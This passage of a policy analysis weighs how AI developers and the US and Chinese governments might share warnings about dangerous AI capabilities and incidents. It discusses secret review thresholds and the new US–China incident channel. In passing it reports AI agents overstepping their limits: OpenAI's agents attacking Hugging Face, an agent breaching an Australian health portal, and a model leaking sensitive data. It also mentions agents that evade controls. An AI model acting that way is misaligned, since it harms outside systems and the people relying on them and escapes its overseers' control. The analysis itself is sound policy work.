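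A developer could also promise in its own safety policy to tell competitors. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company only "may also consider" informing organisations outside government. Anthropic's July 2026 promise to report serious bypasses of its safeguards quickly was made to the government rather than to competitors. A company could easily write a policy that committed it to tell the Forum's members within a fixed number of days. Competitors could then infer from silence that the company had found nothing or had not tested.

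### The unpublished White House framework

The American government is setting up its own way of learning about dangerous capabilities. According to a summary from the House Republican Policy Committee, an executive order of 2 June 2026 created a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack and for deciding which count as "covered frontier models". The order also created a voluntary framework for developers and the government to arrange early access to these models, for security testing and for trusted partners. A separate clearinghouse at the Treasury would coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws. It resembles the coordinator in the 2024 disclosure proposal, but handles software flaws rather than findings about AI models.

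The White House completed the framework by early August and decided not to publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to The Next Web. Officials then briefed major AI companies at a closed meeting on 4 August. According to the Center for AI Safety, companies can submit a model for up to 30 days of government review before release, focused on cyber capabilities. The system may be less voluntary than it sounds, because the government had already used export controls to force Anthropic's models offline in June.

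The order also classified the threshold at which the framework covers a model. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials will share the threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) defines a covered model in general terms as a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

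Keeping the threshold secret gives competitors less evidence that a particular dangerous capability is feasible. If a competitor hears that the government is reviewing a model, it cannot look up which capability caused concern, as it could with a company's published safety policy. But a developer that does not know the threshold cannot tell when its own model is getting close to it. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. Smaller developers, which are also outside the Forum, may therefore be the least informed. Democratic senators have called for a detailed public framework, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, has requested the document under freedom-of-information law. The government could meet much of this demand by publishing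 the procedure while keeping the test questions and exact thresholds secret.

The known terms do not commit officials to warn one developer about another's finding. Officials would be well placed to do so, because they may see several companies' models before release and could ask one company to run a particular test without naming the competitor whose model prompted the request. A government request would also be less likely than a direct message between companies to look like an agreement between competitors.

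At first the framework excluded models with publicly downloadable weights. Early review is especially important for these models, since nobody can recall them after release. On 12 August, WIRED reported that the White House planned to include them once they reached the frontier, according to the Center for AI Safety. Many leading open models come from Chinese companies, which have little reason to volunteer an unreleased model for an American security review.

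## Warnings between the United States and China

A detailed private warning to a Chinese developer would probably have to pass between the American and Chinese governments, because the Frontier Model Forum has no Chinese members and export controls may limit what companies can tell foreign developers. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a computer network. They did not agree to tell each other when a model crosses a biological or cyber threshold.

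### The September agreement

The talks grew partly out of a worry about non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal gangs. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two countries would draw up a protocol to keep advanced models away from such groups. According to *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026), Bessent added that the United States could have these discussions because it was in the lead.

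On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. He told reporters that the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Trump and President Xi Jinping endorsed the plan in Washington later that week.

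Each government then published its own text. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", a further exchange by November and a communication channel for incidents. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, has the same three points.

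The main difference is that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text keeps "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry responded that it respected the American wording, according to *中美同意建立AI对话机制*, an article in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. Neither government's passage on AI defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or names an office that would receive the report.

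China's Commerce Ministry added that Bessent and He would lead the dialogue and had already held its first session during the September talks (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). A journalist then asked the foreign ministry whether this narrow arrangement was closer to American thinking than to China's preference for broad international rules. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should be the main channel but that China was also willing to talk to Washington directly (Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*). Trump said he did not want to integrate the two countries' AI programmes and wanted to keep the American lead.

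### What November added

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also confirmed that they planned to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. The next step was planned for Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November.

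Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese summary promised greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

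After returning home, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's main achievements. The agreement limits how each side uses AI in war but does not oblige either to share findings. Neither government appears to have announced in Shenzhen that the incident channel was working or that the exchange on testing had begun.

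Relations were getting worse in other ways. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that an American rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in December.

### Incidents and thresholds

An incident has already happened and may have harmed the other country. If an American company's AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing might think the United States had attacked on purpose, and a quick message could prevent that misunderstanding. A threshold finding concerns something a model could do but may never have done outside a test, so the sender has more time and a less obvious need to tell anyone.

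A warning about an incident also reveals less than a warning about a new capability. When an agent has broken into a Chinese network, investigators there can learn much of what it can do from the traces it left, and they mostly learn from an American message who was responsible. A notice that an unreleased model has crossed a threshold reveals a capability that Beijing might otherwise not hear about for weeks or months.

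The line between an incident and a capability finding is not always clear. Beijing would learn nearly as much about what is feasible from an incident inside an American laboratory, with no foreign victim, as from a threshold finding. The Hugging Face breach was both an incident and strong evidence of what OpenAI's models could do.

| Message | Example | What the two governments have announced |
|---|---|---|
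| Incident notice | An AI agent breaks into a foreign hospital's network | A channel, with no published definition of an incident |
| Testing practice | How long to test a model, and with which tools | An exchange that Bessent expects |
| Threshold notice | An unreleased model reaches a company's biological threshold | No commitment |
| Warning about the recipient's own model | Tests show that a Chinese model is unusually good at hacking | No commitment |

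Officials could still raise a threshold finding in the dialogue, which exists to exchange views on risks. Bessent and He have already discussed such dangers in general terms. Their talks covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by non-state actors for cyber or biological attacks, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. But neither government has published a promise to disclose a specific finding if it learns of one.

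### What each side would need at home

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that before the United States and China could warn each other about serious AI incidents, both would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report them. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Triolo thought each side would probably need technical staff for this, who could work in an existing safety institution or a new regulator.

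Neither country seems to have a complete system of this kind. In October, Bessent said that the American government's reviews of new models were voluntary, but that it reserved the right to step in if a laboratory pressed ahead despite safety concerns. OpenAI promised in September to regularly disclose unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, but that is one company's policy. China is developing mandatory standards and security assessments, including a national standard for the safety of AI agents, according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*. These could give Chinese officials more power to demand information than American officials have, though a safety standard does not by itself require a company to report its test results.

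Reporting also depends on the company understanding what happened. OpenAI did not realise at first that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the victim had been Chinese, Washington could not have learned straight away whose agents were responsible, even under a strict reporting law. An incident channel would therefore need to let a country under attack ask whether the other side's companies had lost control of an AI system, as well as let each side report its own incidents.

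Analysts differ over what should trigger a message. Triolo suggested unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. Triolo's trigger would cover many more cases and apply earlier, because an agent normally has to get into a system before it can damage it. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals, which would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's.

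Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The first category is closest to a dangerous-capability finding, because a model that behaves unexpectedly in a laboratory may reveal an ability before it does any harm. She thought both countries' leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

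None of these triggers is a test score. To add a test score, the two governments would need a common definition of a dangerous capability, which even American companies do not yet share. The US government also classifies its own threshold for reviewing models, so American officials could not easily tell their Chinese counterparts what they consider reportable.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the governments could agree on much more and thought the September results might already be close to the limit of what their relationship allows. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggested a more modest goal, that each country begin explaining how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Such a conversation could convey some of the same information as a threshold notice without revealing how advanced any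 particular model was.

### What Bessent said about China's open models

On 3 October Axios published an interview in which Bessent said of the Chinese, "I think that they didn't realize how powerful their open source models are." He said that these models, whose weights anyone can download, had no guardrails. He also estimated that they were 80 to 90 per cent as powerful as American ones, but did not explain how he had measured this.

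On his account, China was the kind of rival that gains most from a warning, because it had a capability without knowing it. The warning would not save China any development time, since its companies had already built the model. But a government that learns its companies' models are good at hacking could give those models to its intelligence services as well as ask the companies for safeguards.

Bessent said that a mishap in which a Chinese model, Kimi, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic had helped the Chinese realise how powerful the technology was. His account does not show that an American warning changed Chinese minds. If he is right, direct experience of a failure did at least part of what a warning is supposed to do. It taught China about a model that leaks data, which is a different problem from a model that helps someone make a weapon.

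Bessent's account also calls for caution because he was guessing at what officials in another government had believed, and he had an interest in presenting his talks as a success. He has also exaggerated the danger of Chinese models. Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos* reports that on 20 November he claimed any AI-based attack seen today originates in them, but OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face four months earlier.

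Officials in Beijing may also suspect a commercial motive when an American minister calls Chinese models dangerous. In November the American administration was considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI. A Chinese developer has little reason to run a test when the warning comes in a television interview, alongside an argument for keeping the American lead. The developer might be more likely to run one if the warning came privately, with results it could check.

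### What Eric Xu said about speeding up

Two weeks before Bessent's interview appeared, Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, gave a different explanation of why Chinese developers were less alarmed. He told reporters in Shanghai that American companies might see risks that Chinese ones could not, because the American companies had far more computing power and perhaps more advanced models. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too.

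His remarks followed months of public warnings from American laboratories, including Amodei's call that month for slower development. Chinese developers had heard those warnings, and Xu did not dismiss them, but he took them partly as evidence that the Americans were further ahead than outsiders could see, since "maybe only they themselves know where they are". The race models predict a very similar reaction when a competitor learns that it is behind.

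Xu was drawn to the general level of American models and did not express interest in a biological or cyber capability for its own sake. The feasibility signal in this case was therefore the broad message that if American models are advanced enough to frighten the people who build them, Chinese models ought to be better too. A warning that omitted all details about biology or hacking would still have conveyed this.

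Xu's words do not show that any company changed its plans. He hedged them with "maybe" and added that China had to balance development against managing the risks. Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*, notes that the New York Post gave a stronger version, in which Chinese researchers must increase their speed. Huawei is also the main Chinese supplier of the equipment that trains AI models, so it profits when developers want more computing power. That motive was perhaps weaker than it looks, because Xu said the same day that Huawei could not make enough equipment to meet demand in China. American chip restrictions also limit how far developers could have followed his advice.

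Others share his premise. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the Wall Street Journal that people in American laboratories might see more dangerous things because their research is closer to the frontier. This is plausible for the newest dangers, such as large groups of agents that evade controls, but less convincing for the thresholds that American companies announced in 2025. OpenAI was already treating models as High in biology five months before it released GPT-5.2, which CAISI considers close in overall ability to the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Overall ability is only a rough guide to skill in biology, but Chinese developers could probably have found some of the same warning signs in models they already had.

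Xu attributed the lack of alarm to Chinese models being too weak to show the danger, whereas Bessent thought the Chinese had underestimated their own models. Test results on cyber capabilities, where the best open models are 4 to 7 months behind, support Bessent's view. They also suggest that an American official who wanted to persuade Beijing should talk about Chinese models, because China cannot check a claim about a secret American model, and such a claim makes China look further behind.

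### What public tests already reveal

British and American government testers have published comparisons of Chinese and American models, so the public already has much of this information. A Chinese developer can learn from AISI's results roughly how far its models trail in hacking, so a private notice that some American model is good at hacking would add very little.

American officials can test China's open models without asking permission, and they may understand some of the dangers better than officials in Beijing do. Chinese testers have no such access to unreleased American models, so they depend on what the developers and the US government choose to publish.

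Timing is the bigger problem, because foreign testers can examine an open model only after its developer has released it, when nobody can recall the copies. Only the developer, or a Chinese institution with early access, can test it in time to change the decision to release it. The planned exchange on testing before release could therefore be more useful than another published score. It might lead Chinese companies to test open models for biological and cyber capabilities before publishing the weights, without requiring the Americans to disclose any of their own findings.

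### Why tests are harder to share than rules

Sharing tests with a rival state has its own risks. Bucknall and colleagues asked which areas of AI safety research would suit cooperation between rivals, and considered verification methods and common protocols better candidates than evaluations of dangerous capabilities. A verification method lets one country check a claim about another's AI, such as a claim about how the other country used its computer chips, ideally without exposing the model itself. A protocol is an agreed procedure, such as the steps for reporting an incident. Both can work even if neither government knows what the other's best model can do.

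A test for a dangerous capability contains more sensitive knowledge, such as the weaknesses of the networks that a simulated cyberattack is based on. A set of biological questions shows which steps specialists think are hardest for an attacker. A state that ran a rival's test on its own model and returned the scores would also reveal how strong that model was.

Trust is also harder to establish in testing. A government that receives a test from its rival has to consider whether the rival designed it to miss something or to extract information about the model. Verification methods have to work despite the same suspicion, but their designers normally assume that the parties do not trust each other.

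The practices that Bessent wants to exchange could fall on either side of this line. Advice to test a model with its refusals removed, give it web access and repeat the tests after further training is mostly procedure, and American companies have already published much of it. The test questions, the scores and the prompts that produced the best performance are riskier to share. Beijing would learn what worries Washington even from a list of topics, much as al-Zawahiri learned from his enemies' public fears.

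The Canadian proposal for sorting such material among the public, trusted organisations and the model's developer does not fit a rival state well. A Chinese safety institute might be technically qualified for the trusted group but answer to a government that wants cyber weapons. If the testers treated it as part of the public, it would get no more information than a journalist, even when its country's companies were about to release a dangerous model.

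The scheme could have a separate category for rival governments. This category might include the kind of test worth running, the type of model to run it on, the safeguards that worked, and results for the recipient's own published models. It would leave out elicitation techniques, private test questions and scores for unreleased American models. Officials could then decide quickly what to send, instead of restarting the argument after each finding.

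### Whether to tell Beijing

The main argument for telling Beijing is that a model released by a Chinese company can help attackers anywhere, including in the United States, so Americans benefit directly if the company tests it first. China has reason to care too, because its own hospitals and power stations are exposed to the same attackers. Its government can also make rules for every Chinese developer, so one convincing message could reach companies that no American laboratory has any contact with.

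Lead times are fairly short too, so a leading Chinese developer would gain little time from a notice, especially if the American company was about to announce the finding anyway. A government that has received accurate warnings before may also be more willing to believe a message in a crisis. McGuire had doubts about what the talks could achieve, but thought they could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence.

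However, China might want the capability for itself. Bessent has said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. An official who believes that will see any help to China as dangerous. The same day, three American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the units of text that models process, from American models. Beijing has rejected such accusations as groundless. If they are true, these companies could also use a notice that a particular model has an unusual skill to choose which model to copy from, at least after outsiders gained access to it.

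Beijing may also doubt that the danger is real. Its foreign ministry has called appeals to slow down AI "fear-mongering". *L'IA chinoise n'est pas assez performante pour détecter les risques*, by Hall, Pan and Baptista, reports that Chinese researchers and state media saw these appeals as a way to preserve the American lead. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators attributed even the American request for talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand. If a recipient believes in the capability but doubts the danger, a warning gives it a reason to hurry and no reason to be careful.

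Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that a warning has a 20 per cent chance of leading China to add safeguards, that these would prevent six months of use without safeguards, and that a month in which the Chinese state has the capability is as harmful as a month of such use. The warning then does more good than harm only if it speeds up Chinese work by less than 1.2 months. If the chance of safeguards were 50 per cent, the limit would be three months. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on whether Beijing believes the warning.

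A bare notice sent shortly before a company announces the same thing publicly would probably save a Chinese programme far less than five weeks. Elicitation methods or training details might save more time. Warnings about published Chinese models are the most promising, because the developer can confirm them. They come too late for that model but can still change how the developer tests its next one.

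American politics may hinder sharing even where the case for it is good. Bessent credited the American lead with making talks possible. As China catches up, officials in Washington may therefore become less willing to share anything, even though sharing would then reveal the least. McGuire saw a similar problem in Beijing, where leaders have less interest in restraint because they are close enough behind to believe they can win.

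A regular exchange would also reveal less than one that officials used only when something was wrong. If American testers normally discussed their methods with Chinese counterparts twice a year and then cancelled a meeting on biology, Beijing could draw the kind of conclusion that Flerov drew when physics journals stopped publishing on fission. A fixed timetable and list of topics would make such inferences harder. Triolo thought an incident channel could remain useful even when tensions were high, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected the sensitive information shared through it.
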